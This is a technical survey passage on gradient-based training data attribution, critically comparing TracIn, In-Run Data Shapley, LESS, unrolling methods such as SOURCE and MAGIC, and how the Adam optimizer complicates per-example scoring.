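To save memory, many researchers compute gradient scores from only part of the network, usually the last layer. Garima and colleagues used only the last linear layer in their TracIn experiments on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Wikipedia articles, but all the parameters on MNIST. Wang and colleagues write that TracIn's implementation used only the last linear layer and count this against it, but that is wrong for MNIST, and the method doesn't require this restriction. Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, found that leaving out layers distorts the scores substantially, and developed ways to compress the gradient of a whole language model so that layers don't have to be left out.

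The last layer may be a particularly poor choice. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) describe a "cancellation effect", in which many training examples have large gradients for the same weights but push them in opposite directions. The weights hardly move, yet each of these examples gets a large positive or negative score. They measure the effect by adding up the lengths of all the individual gradients, multiplying by the learning rate, and dividing by the distance the weights moved.

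They tested the idea on a small network that sorts news articles by topic. For each test article, they removed the training articles with the highest scores (its proponents), retrained the network and recorded how much its prediction for the correct class changed. They then did the same with the lowest-scoring articles (its opponents). Removing proponents should lower the prediction, and removing opponents should raise it.

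| Layer used for the scores | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Scores from the last layer were nearly useless here, and the examples scored as opponents actually helped. Yeh and colleagues suggest that different examples share much of the same logic in late layers. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. They caution that the result may not hold for models that generate text.

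Later experiments on larger models support a different remedy. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, corrupted part of the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, scored the examples with different groups of layers, removed the 30% that looked least useful and retrained. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, the middle attention layers worked best, and the cancellation ratio did not reliably indicate which layers to use. Yeh and colleagues were looking for the examples behind one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra were looking for bad data in general, so the best layer may depend on the purpose.

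None of this favors per-step scoring over checkpoints. A per-step sum over all parameters also includes the last layer, and in the table above, scores from all layers did no better than scores from the first layer alone. Cancellation is also not an error if the aim is to divide up a loss reduction. The correctly labeled and mislabeled examples that earlier shared a batch had scores of $+0.25$ and $-0.25$ although the parameter never moved, and those scores were right. But leaving out a layer omits the part of the loss reduction that came from its weights.

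### The mislabeled-data test and LESS

Wang and colleagues also included a checkpoint method in their search for wrong labels among 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for 50 epochs, or passes over the data. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a mislabeled image ranks as worse than a correctly labeled one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUROC | Standard deviation over three runs |
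|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.760 | 0.018 |
| Second-order In-Run Shapley | 0.680 | 0.048 |
| First-order In-Run Shapley | 0.678 | 0.045 |
| Influence functions | 0.654 | 0.054 |
| TRAK, 25 checkpoints | 0.617 | 0.021 |
| Retraining-based Data Shapley | 0.582 | 0.029 |
| LESS | 0.550 | 0.032 |

KNN-Shapley, which scores an image by how well its label fits those of similar images, clearly did best. In-Run Shapley beat influence functions by about half a standard deviation, which is too small a lead to mean much with three runs. It beat LESS by a much larger margin.

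LESS is a descendant of TracInCP that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LESS* for choosing fine-tuning data. It would be natural to read its low score as the price of using five checkpoints instead of every step, but LESS differs from the per-step sum in other ways as well:

| | First-order In-Run Shapley | LESS in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Every step that used the image | Epochs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 |
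| Training side of the product | The image's gradient | The step that Adam would take on the image |
| Length of the gradient | Counts towards the score | Removed by cosine similarity |
| Compression | None | Random projection to 2,048 numbers |

The cosine may matter most, because mislabeled images tend to have large gradients and LESS discards gradient length. In Nautiyal's separate test for wrong labels, gradient length alone reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.70 for the loss. Self-influence, which ranks examples in the same order as gradient length, also reached 0.79.

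The cosine makes sense for its original purpose. Xia and colleagues average the gradient over the tokens of an answer, so short answers have the largest gradients. The plain dot product therefore heavily favoured short answers, and the models trained on that selection were markedly worse.

The compression probably hurt as well. Wang and colleagues describe 2,048 dimensions as the original recommendation, but Xia and colleagues used 8,192. Using a quarter as many dimensions doubles the random error of the projected dot products.

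Xia and colleagues also designed LESS for a different purpose. They wanted to predict which examples would help in a later run, not to divide up the loss reduction of a finished run. LESS trains a model briefly on a random 5% of the candidate data, saves a checkpoint after each of four epochs, and uses the gradients of the LoRA weights to make its predictions. A fair comparison between scoring at checkpoints and scoring at every step would compute both sums from the same gradients in the same run, as Garima and colleagues did on MNIST.

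### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Single-checkpoint scores remain common on language models. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, reports GPT-2 results labeled TracIn that use only the final checkpoint. Such results may provide little information about the per-step sum.

More checkpoints don't necessarily help with finding the source of a fact. In the benchmark of invented facts by Yu and colleagues, the choice of loss mattered far more than the number of checkpoints. With the standard loss, both the plain dot product and TracIn with eight checkpoints did poorly. The changes that fixed the dot product also brought TracIn close to a perfect score on the made-up functions.

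The dot product may also pick up the wrong kind of similarity. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* reports experiments in which the similarity of two gradients depended on the format of the answer rather than the content of the task. The examples that LESS selected were skewed towards the format of the target task, which disputes Xia and colleagues' claim that LESS looks past surface cues to find examples that require the same reasoning. Scoring every step wouldn't remove the bias towards format, since each term in the sum is the same kind of dot product.

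Reinforcement learning is a more natural setting for per-step scores. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies TracIn-style scores to PPO, an algorithm that trains a language model on answers the model has just written. PPO uses these answers for a few updates and then replaces them, so there is no fixed training set to revisit at a later checkpoint. Scoring during the run requires only that the validation examples be fixed before training, which is still possible here.

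## What the Shapley axioms guarantee about a single training run

The Shapley value satisfies its four axioms for every utility function, so In-Run Data Shapley satisfies them for the game that defines it. Wang and colleagues base much of their argument on this, presenting the axioms as fairness properties and writing that their scores adhere to them. How much the axioms guarantee about the training data depends on what the game's payoffs measure.

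### What the in-run payoffs measure

The whole-run game is the sum of one-step games, each starting from the parameters that training on the full data had reached by that step. To measure $U(S)$ directly, one would replay the run and, at each step, apply only the gradients of the examples in $S$, record the change in test loss, and then set the parameters to the values they had after that step in the full run.

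$U(S)$ differs from the loss change that training on $S$ alone would produce, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. A model trained on $S$ alone would diverge from the full run at the first step where the full run used an example outside $S$.

The payoff that matches their description comes from a different game. Start from the same initial parameters, keep the batch schedule and learning rates, skip every example outside $S$, and let the parameters go wherever that leads. Call this the retraining game for the run, and write $V(S)$ for the resulting loss reduction. For the identical examples $a$ and $b$ from the one-parameter model, which the run used one after the other with a learning rate of 0.5, the payoffs are:

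| | In-run game, exact | In-run game, first-order | Retraining game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of $a$ alone | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Payoff of $b$ alone | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Payoff of both | 0.469 | 0.625 | 0.469 |
| Shapley value of $a$ | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.234 |
| Shapley value of $b$ | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0.234 |

In the exact in-run game, $b$ alone is worth 0.094, because the step on $a$ has already moved the parameter to $w = 0.5$ when the step on $b$ begins. In the retraining game, a model trained on $b$ alone starts at 0, moves to 0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.375. The two games differ only in this payoff, but $a$ and $b$ have equal Shapley values in the retraining game, while in the exact in-run game the value of $a$ is four times that of $b$.

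In every run with one example per step, the exact in-run payoffs of $a$ and $b$ (without a Taylor approximation) also add up to the payoff of the pair. Larger batches introduce interactions, but only between examples in the same batch.

The two games are closely related if the run makes a single pass over the data, as large language model training often does. The Shapley value averages a player's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could join. Suppose the run used one example per step, and consider the order in which it used them. When $z$ joins, the examples already present are those the run had used before it, and training on them gives $w_t$. The marginal contribution of $z$ in the retraining game is then the loss reduction at its own step, which is its exact in-run score.

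The Shapley value of the retraining game averages an example's marginal contribution over all orders of the examples. With larger batches, exact In-Run Data Shapley averages the same contributions but leaves out most of the orders, keeping only those that preserve the actual sequence of batches and shuffle the examples within each batch. The same is true of a run with several passes if each use of an example counts as a separate player.

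### The axioms one by one

The restricted set of orders makes it possible to check each axiom against retraining. For the null player axiom, if adding an example to a subset never changes the result of training, the example's marginal contribution is zero in every order, so its exact in-run score is also zero. Readers of the scores are more likely to rely on the converse, that an example with a score of zero had no effect, but this is false.

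For instance, a linear model has two parameters that start at (0, 0), and it is trained with the squared loss from the regression example and a learning rate of 0.5. The run trains first on example $c$, with input (0, 1) and target 1, and then on example $d$, with input (1, 1) and target 1. The test example has input (1, 0) and target 1. The step on $c$ changes only the second parameter, which has no effect on the test prediction, so $c$ scores zero. But the step also raises the prediction for $d$ from 0 to 0.5, which halves the gradient at the next step. The run ends with a test loss of 0.281, compared with 0.125 without $c$. Training on $c$ therefore made the test loss worse, which its score does not show. The Shapley value of $c$ in the retraining game is −0.078.

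A useful example can also score zero. If the learning rate for $a$ and $b$ were 1, the step on $a$ would move the parameter to the target and leave no loss for the step on $b$ to remove. The scores would be 0.5 and 0, although $b$ would have reduced the loss by the same amount if $a$ had been missing.

First-order scores can violate even the axiom itself when steps are very long. With a learning rate of 2, training only on $a$ moves the parameter from 0 to 2, past the minimum at 1, and leaves the test loss unchanged. Yet the first-order score of $a$ is 2.

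Symmetry is the axiom that weakens most in a single training run. Wang and colleagues explain it as assigning "equal scores to equally impactful data points". In the retraining game, $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable, and each gets 0.234. In the in-run game, $a$ alone earns 0.375 and $b$ alone earns 0.094, so they are not interchangeable. The axiom therefore does not apply to them, and their unequal scores do not violate it. In this game, symmetry guarantees equal scores only to identical examples that share their batches. A rule that averages over the restricted orders satisfies the other three axioms in the retraining game but violates symmetry.

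Identical examples can get very different scores in practice. Wang and colleagues tracked the average score of each data source in the Pile over the first 10,000 steps of a run, using a mathematical text as the test example. The scores shrank towards zero as training went on, and they conclude that data used later improves the model less. The total for general web pages was positive for the first few steps, quickly became negative, and then approached zero. They suggest that general text helps at first because it teaches the basics of language. If so, two copies of one web page could get scores of opposite sign because one came a few thousand steps later. Wang and colleagues see this dependence on order as an advantage, since retraining-based Data Shapley can't capture it.

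In both games, linearity lets one add up a training example's scores over test examples. Removal effects can be added the same way, because the change in a sum of losses is the sum of the changes, so linearity is no reason to prefer Shapley values.

Linearity also justifies adding the scores over steps, but only because the whole-run game is defined as a sum of one-step games. Linearity does not imply that the payoff from training on a subset is such a sum, and for $b$ the two numbers differ (0.375 and 0.094).

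Of the Shapley axioms, efficiency carries over best to a single training run. The exact in-run scores always sum to the true loss reduction, here 0.469, while the first-order scores sum to 0.625, a third too high.

In the one-parameter model it is easy to see how this error depends on the learning rate. If the parameter is a distance $e$ from the target before a step, the first-order estimate of the loss reduction is $\eta e^2$. The step shortens the distance to $(1 - \eta)e$, so the true reduction is

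$$\tfrac12 e^2 - \tfrac12 (1-\eta)^2 e^2 = \eta e^2 \left(1 - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\right)$$

The ratio between the two is the same at every step, so it is also the ratio for a run of any length. The estimate is a third too high at a learning rate of 0.5 and half a percent too high at 0.01. In a neural network, the error depends on the learning rate multiplied by the curvature of the test loss along each step, which varies during training. Wang and colleagues measured the error at individual GPT-2 training steps but did not compare the sum of all scores with the total loss reduction of a run.

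### Exact Shapley values of an approximate payoff

Wang and colleagues argue that their approach "adheres to the fairness axioms" because its scores are exact Shapley values of an approximate payoff, whereas randomly sampled orders give only estimates of Shapley values.

The argument proves very little, because any list of scores is the exact Shapley value of some game. If each example gets a random number and a subset's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers, the game is additive, so its Shapley values are those random numbers, and they satisfy all four axioms. The axioms constrain how to divide a payoff once someone has chosen it. They are useful only if the approximate payoff is close to one that people care about.

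The GPT-2 experiment is good evidence that the first-order payoff is close to the exact in-run payoff for a single step at ordinary learning rates. It is not evidence that the first-order payoff is close to the payoff from training on a subset, and the two-step example shows that a smaller learning rate would not make them close. As the learning rate shrinks, the first-order game approaches the exact in-run game, which still values $b$ at parameters that the run could not have reached without $a$.

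### Three replies from Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. Their main reply is that they want to value the contribution of data to one particular model. They call the method a "contribution accountant", and it is sound as a record of those contributions. In the actual run, the step on $a$ lowered the test loss four times as much as the step on $b$, and the exact scores correctly reflect this.

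Someone interested in a particular model can also ask a counterfactual question, though, about how that model would have behaved if its training data had been different. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call this single-model data attribution in *MAGIC*, where they fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness. For this question, $a$ and $b$ are equally important, since removing either one raises the final loss by 0.094.

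The second reply, in a remark on model-specific attribution, is that a training run depends on a sequence of examples, whereas the Shapley value requires a function of a set. Wang and colleagues say that extending the axioms to sequences is not straightforward. Earlier researchers avoided the difficulty by defining the payoff as an average over all possible runs, but that average does not describe any single run.

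One can still define a payoff for every subset in a single run. The retraining game does this by keeping the schedule and skipping examples outside the subset. Ilyas and Engstrom do the same by giving each example a weight, where a weight of zero means the example is absent.

The remark identifies a real difficulty with symmetry. Examples $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable in the retraining game only because the run contains nothing else. If the run used a different example $c$ between them, training on $a$ and $c$ would visit $a$ first, while training on $b$ and $c$ would visit $c$ first, so the two models could differ. Guaranteeing equal scores for identical examples requires averaging over data orders, and the scores then describe the algorithm again rather than the single run.

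The third reply is that retraining-based values are unstable, while In-Run Data Shapley treats the run's random choices as fixed and always returns the same scores for that run.

But training the model again with a different shuffle would change the scores, and in the two-step example $a$ and $b$ would swap theirs. Stability within one run is useful for debugging the deployed model, but it does not help in judging whether a document is good training data.

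### The same problem in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some or all of the participants, each trains it on its own data, and the server combines the updates. Wang and colleagues credit a 2020 paper, *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, with a similar idea to theirs, which is to compute the participants' Shapley values separately for each round. Each participant corresponds to a training example, and each round to a training step.

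The problem with symmetry therefore reappears whenever the server selects only some participants in each round. Suppose two hospitals hold identical records, and the server selects one in the first round and the other in the second. If they behave like the examples $a$ and $b$, the first hospital gets a score of 0.375 and the second gets 0.094. If the server never selects a third hospital with the same records, that hospital is a null player in every round and gets zero.

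Round-by-round valuation is harder to defend in federated learning than for single texts in a language model's training set. A participant in federated learning is often an institution that has agreed to take part, and it does not control whom the server selects. One could average over the possible selections, but the server would then have to estimate updates from participants it did not select. Round-by-round valuation avoids that work, but its values depend on which participants the server happened to select.

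### Following an example's effect through later steps

An example's in-run score covers only the step in which the example is used. Estimating the removal effect also requires knowing how later steps would have changed. Without $a$, the parameter would have been at 0 instead of 0.5 when the run reached $b$. The step on $b$ would then have been twice as long, making up half of the difference. In general, each later step changes a small disturbance in the parameters by a factor that depends on the curvature of the training loss.

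*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, gives the resulting first-order estimate for a training example $z$ used at step $t$:

$$\eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_T, z')^\top \left[ \prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] g_t(z)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the training loss summed over batch $k$, whereas the second-order Shapley formula uses the Hessian of the test loss. The matrix product propagates the example's effect on the parameters through every later step. A positive value means removing the example would raise the final test loss. The formula goes back to a 2019 paper by Hara and colleagues, and this kind of calculation is called unrolling because it follows the run step by step.

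The formula differs from TracIn in two ways. It uses the test gradient of the finished model where TracIn uses the test gradient at step $t$, and it includes the product for the later steps. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method between the two called HyDRA. Its fast version sets all the Hessians to zero, which leaves TracIn's formula with the final test gradient, apart from the treatment of weight decay. The estimates for the two-step example are:

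| Estimate | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn: test gradient at the time of the step | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| HyDRA, fast version: test gradient at the end | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Unrolling: test gradient at the end, later steps included | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| True removal effect | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Unrolling gives the identical examples equal scores even though it follows the actual order of the data. Its estimate is a third too low because it describes a small change in an example's weight, and full removal is a large change in a two-step run. Unrolling also captures the damage done by $c$ in the earlier example, where the in-run score was zero. It estimates an effect of −0.188, and the true removal effect is −0.156.

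The three methods below all build on this idea. They differ in how they avoid storing and multiplying enormous matrices.

#### Data value embedding

Only the first factor in the formula depends on the test example, so Wang, Song and colleagues calculate the rest for each training example and store it in compressed form. They call the result the training example's data value embedding. The score for any new test example is then the dot product of this embedding and the test example's gradient on the finished model. This removes the main practical limitation of In-Run Data Shapley, the need to choose the test data before training.

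Data value embedding calculates the embeddings backwards from the last step and replaces each Hessian with a matrix built from the batch's gradients. An example's embedding is then its own scaled gradient minus a multiple of every later example's embedding. The multiple is larger when the two examples have similar gradients. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses influence if many similar texts follow it. The second-order In-Run formula accounts for such redundancy only within one batch, while data value embedding accounts for it across the run.

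In the most direct test, the researchers trained small networks on handwritten digits, removed single examples, and retrained with the same batch order. For a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between predicted and true removal effects over 100 examples was 0.818 when they removed the example from only the last epoch and 0.682 when they removed it from every epoch. The second figure better reflects how well the method predicts the effect of deleting a record, because few training steps follow a removal from the last epoch, so errors have less time to accumulate. In a similar test on a simple fully connected network, standard influence functions showed almost no correlation with the true effects.

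The researchers trained Pythia-410M, a language model, on 1% of the Pile and studied how an example's influence on the final model depends on when the run used it. They divided out the learning rate to make the steps comparable. Influence was large for a very short period at the start, small for a long middle stretch, and then rose steadily towards the end.

In-run scores, by contrast, shrink as training goes on. Late examples lower the loss only slightly when the run uses them, because the model has already learned most of what it will learn. But removing them makes a relatively large difference, because few steps remain to overwrite or duplicate their effect. A low in-run score for late data is therefore a poor guide to whether the final model depends on it.

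A verbatim copy can show the same effect. The researchers trained GPT-2 for three epochs and used one of the training texts, about a military video game, as the test example. After the first epoch, a different text, about war history, had the greatest influence. The copy had appeared in the middle part of that epoch, and later training had weakened its effect. The copy ranked first after the second and third epochs.

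#### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. The product over thousands of steps then becomes a simple function of the curvature. Over a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, an earlier parameter change along a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is multiplied by about $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$.

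Training shrinks early parameter changes much faster in directions of high curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01, a change along a direction with curvature 1 shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after 1,000 steps, while 90% of a change along a direction with curvature 0.01 remains. In-run scores don't reflect this difference, because they measure the immediate drop in test loss whether or not the parameter change lasts.

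SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints and does not require a record of when the run used each example. It estimates an example's average effect over the possible batch orders within a segment, so identical examples get identical scores. With one segment, it reduces approximately to influence functions. With several segments, it can handle a model that trains first on one dataset and then on another, a case that standard influence functions do not naturally handle.

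Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TracIn, influence functions, TRAK and a similarity baseline on image, text and tabular data. They calculated the linear datamodeling score from 100 random halves of each training set, with at least five retrainings per half. SOURCE scored highest on every task when all methods used checkpoints from a single training run, and on all but one task when they averaged scores over ten runs.

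In a second test, they took test examples that a model classified correctly, removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful, and retrained the model. Removing the examples picked by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing those picked by TracIn or the other methods.

Bae and colleagues write that the connection between TracInCP and counterfactual retraining is unclear. Compared with unrolling, TracIn leaves out how all later training steps respond and measures the test gradient too early to describe the final model. Bae and colleagues also found that a good approximation of the Hessian matters for accuracy, which counts against HyDRA's shortcut.

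#### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the derivative exactly. It treats the whole training run as a function from the weights of the training examples to the final test loss, and differentiates that function with REPLAY, an algorithm that works backwards through the run. In the two-step example, MAGIC would give $a$ and $b$ 0.063 each, because unrolling with the true Hessians computes the same derivative.

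They tested it by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining with everything else fixed, and comparing the predicted test losses with the true ones. The average rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

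Those results are far better than anything reported for gradient dot products on such tests, but they require a smooth training procedure, meaning that a small change in an example's weight produces only a small change in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though one can often construct a smooth counterpart. The prediction is also a linear approximation around the full dataset, so it should become less accurate as the removed subset grows.

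MAGIC's scores do not add up to the run's loss reduction. The scores for $a$ and $b$ sum to 0.125 and the exact removal effects sum to 0.188, while the true reduction is 0.469. Removal effects need not sum to the total when examples can substitute for one another.

MAGIC scores could still be called Shapley values on the same terms as TracIn scores. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a subset by adding up the scores of its members, so its approximate payoff is additive, and each example's score is its exact Shapley value under that payoff. TracIn linearly approximates the one-step games at the parameters of the actual run, while MAGIC linearly approximates the retraining game near the full dataset. Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms for their own approximate game, so the axioms can't be used to choose between the two methods.

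MAGIC requires a lot of computation because it needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for every test example, and each pass takes about as much computation as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) reduces the number of passes. Differentiation is linear, so a single pass can process any weighted sum of test losses. The method runs a small number of passes on carefully chosen mixtures of test examples, then estimates the scores for each test example from the results, using one extra forward calculation per pass.

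The best mixtures depend on the purpose. To recover the scores with the lowest squared error, the passes should concentrate on the test examples with the largest scores. To predict the results of retraining, every test example should count equally. Chen and colleagues offer a separate algorithm for each purpose. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, each algorithm outperformed the existing alternatives at its own task with the same number of passes.

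## Training with Adam instead of plain gradient descent

The TracIn formula assumes that each training step subtracts a multiple of the batch gradient from the parameters. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual optimizers for large language models, compute a different step from the same gradients. Garima and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the formula should change with the optimizer, giving Adam as an example, and thought it could be rederived for other optimizers.

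### How Adam updates the parameters

Write $\bar g_t$ for the average gradient of the batch at step $t$. For every parameter, Adam stores a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\bar g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_t^2$$

It then moves each parameter by the ratio of the first average to the square root of the second:

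$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

All these operations apply to each parameter separately. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, which matters only early in training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $\beta_1$ is usually 0.9, so the current batch's gradient makes up 10% of the numerator and gradients from earlier batches make up the rest. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step.

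### Why an Adam step is hard to divide

The first-order Shapley value reduces to a dot product because a plain gradient descent step is a sum with one term per example. Adam's update can't be split up this way because its denominator contains the square of the whole batch's gradient.

The effect is largest at the first step of training, when both averages contain only the current batch. The numerator is then the gradient and the denominator is its absolute value, so Adam moves every parameter that has a non-zero gradient by the learning rate, however large the gradient is. In the earlier regression example, the training gradients were (−1, 0) and (−2, −2), the test gradient was (−2, 0) and the learning rate was 0.1. The table compares the first-order payoffs for a first step with Adam and a step with plain gradient descent:

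| Examples in the step | Parameter change with Adam | Payoff with Adam | Payoff with plain descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 only | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Example 2 only | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With Adam, whichever example joins first adds 0.2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1. Leave-one-out gives each example zero, and Beta Shapley with parameters 4 and 1 gives each 0.16. With plain gradient descent, all three methods gave the same scores. A smaller learning rate would not make them agree under Adam, because it shrinks the payoffs for each example alone and for both together by the same factor.

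The numerator of Adam's update causes a separate problem. If a batch were empty, the parameters would still move, because $m_{t-1}$ holds gradients from earlier batches. The Shapley value requires an empty set of players to have zero value, so the method needs a rule for assigning credit for this movement.

An example's gradient also keeps contributing to updates after its own step. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it enters the numerator with a weight of 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081, and the first seven steps account for about half of the total weight. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) cites work showing that this memory can make batch order a first-order source of variation over short periods of training.

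### Plain-descent scores for a model trained with AdamW

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW but scored it with the formula for plain gradient descent. They trained with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a weight decay of 0.1 and gradient clipping, which scales the batch gradient down to length 1 whenever it is longer. Their search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10 had the same mismatch, since they trained that network with Adam.

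*Data Shapley in One Training Run* acknowledges in an appendix that its scores are derived for plain gradient descent, while its models are trained with Adam. It defends plain descent as an efficient proxy that worked in its experiments. According to the paper, the definition of In-Run Data Shapley can be extended to Adam, but it is hard to compute the scores without forming every example's gradient.

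The mismatch undermines the claim that the scores add up to the run's loss reduction. They add up, approximately, to the loss reductions that plain steps would have produced from each set of parameters the run visited, but the run took Adam steps instead. The two kinds of step can have very different lengths. At Adam's first step, nearly all of GPT-2's 124 million parameters move by about the learning rate, so the step is roughly 11,000 learning rates long. A plain step with a gradient clipped to norm 1 is at most one learning rate long. Adam's later steps are shorter, but their lengths need not match those of plain steps.

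Adam divides each parameter's movement by a different number, which can change the ranking of the examples as well as the total of their scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would therefore not correct them.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how the mismatch affects estimates of the effect of removing a training example. Their co-authors include the first author of the In-Run paper. They left one example out of one training step, continued the run, and recorded the change in the final validation loss. They compared these true effects with unrolling estimates from data value embedding, which assumes plain descent, and from a new version that follows the AdamW update. The table gives each estimate's rank correlation with the true effects at the smallest learning rate they tried for each model.

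| Model and data | Learning rate | Estimate assuming plain descent | Estimate following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

For AdamW, Deng and colleagues remove the example's gradient from the batch gradient and track how the change spreads through the parameters and both running averages. Under plain gradient descent, they could adjust the parameters directly, because removing an example changes them by exactly that example's term in the sum.

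On the fully connected network, the optimizer mismatch made up a larger share of the error at lower learning rates. The error of a Taylor approximation shrinks with the learning rate, but the error from assuming the wrong optimizer doesn't necessarily shrink. These experiments show that assuming plain gradient descent can cause substantial errors in estimated removal effects on language models. They don't measure how far TracIn scores are from each example's share of the loss reduction in an AdamW run.

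### Freezing the optimizer's state

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, by Meng Ding, Zeqing Zhang and colleagues, tries to recover a simple formula. They assume that the optimizer's stored averages from the previous step are fixed, whichever examples are in the batch. They then approximate the denominator with a Taylor expansion around its previous value. With $A = \sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}} + \epsilon$ and a small constant $C$ that is close to $1 - \beta_2$ after the early steps,

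$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} \approx \frac{1}{A} - \frac{C\, g_t(z)^2}{2A^3}$$

Multiplying this by the numerator, $\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t(z)$, gives four products. Ding and colleagues drop the two that contain the square or cube of the gradient. In the sign convention used here, and without the early-step correction, the score is

$$\eta_t \, g_t(z') \cdot \frac{\beta_1 m_{t-1}}{A} \;+\; \eta_t \, g_t(z') \cdot \frac{(1-\beta_1)\, g_t(z)}{A}$$

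They call the first part the history term and the second the linear gradient term. The correction from linearising the denominator appears only in the two products they dropped, so holding the denominator at its previous value would have given the same formula.

The derivation also treats $g_t(z)$ as the gradient of the whole batch, although it is only one example's gradient. In a batch of $b$ examples, each gradient enters the average with weight $1/b$, and the square of the average contains products of different examples' gradients. These products are the interactions that made the payoffs in the regression example non-additive.

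The history term is the same for every example in the batch, and the printed formula includes all of it in each example's score, so the scores of a batch of 16 would count it 16 times. Leaving it out doesn't change the ranking within a batch, but the scores then cover only the movement that the current gradients caused.

One could instead credit the history term to the earlier examples that produced it. If the denominators keep their actual values, an example $z$ used at step $k$ would earn

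$$\sum_{t \ge k} \frac{\eta_t (1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,t-k}}{b}\; g_t(z') \cdot \frac{g_k(z)}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Apart from weight decay and the early-step correction, these scores would add up to the first-order estimate of the run's loss reduction. Momentum alone therefore still allows additive scores, and only Adam's denominator requires an assumption. However, each training gradient must be compared with test gradients from later steps, so one would have to store it for a few dozen steps.

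*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) reaches nearly the same linear gradient term more directly. It freezes AdamW's denominator, drops the history and weight-decay terms as constants, and sets the remaining factor of $1-\beta_1$ to one. LESS instead calculates the step Adam would take if each example were the whole batch. The open-source attribution library *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) implements this version, which needs the optimizer's two running averages at that step. Anyone scoring from saved checkpoints must therefore save those averages as well, which triples the storage.

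Freezing the denominator also affects the speed of the calculation. The ghost dot-product requires a layer's test gradient to be the product of two vectors, and dividing its entries by different numbers breaks that structure. But because the frozen denominator is the same for all training examples, we can compute the divided test gradient once, as a matrix $P$, and then compute $b^\top P a$ for each training example, where $a$ is the layer's input and $b$ is its output gradient.

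### How Theorem 4.1 assigns credit

The main theorem of Ding and colleagues does not contain this split. With the sign reversed, it gives the score of example $z$ at step $t$ as

$$\eta_t \, g_t(z') \cdot \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The example $z$ does not appear on the right-hand side. If $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the averages that the run stored, the right-hand side is the first-order loss reduction of the entire step, and the formula assigns all of it to every example in the batch. According to the proof, adding $z$ to any subset of the batch changes the payoff by this full amount. This is impossible for a batch of more than one example. With 16 examples, the batch's payoff would have to be 16 times itself.

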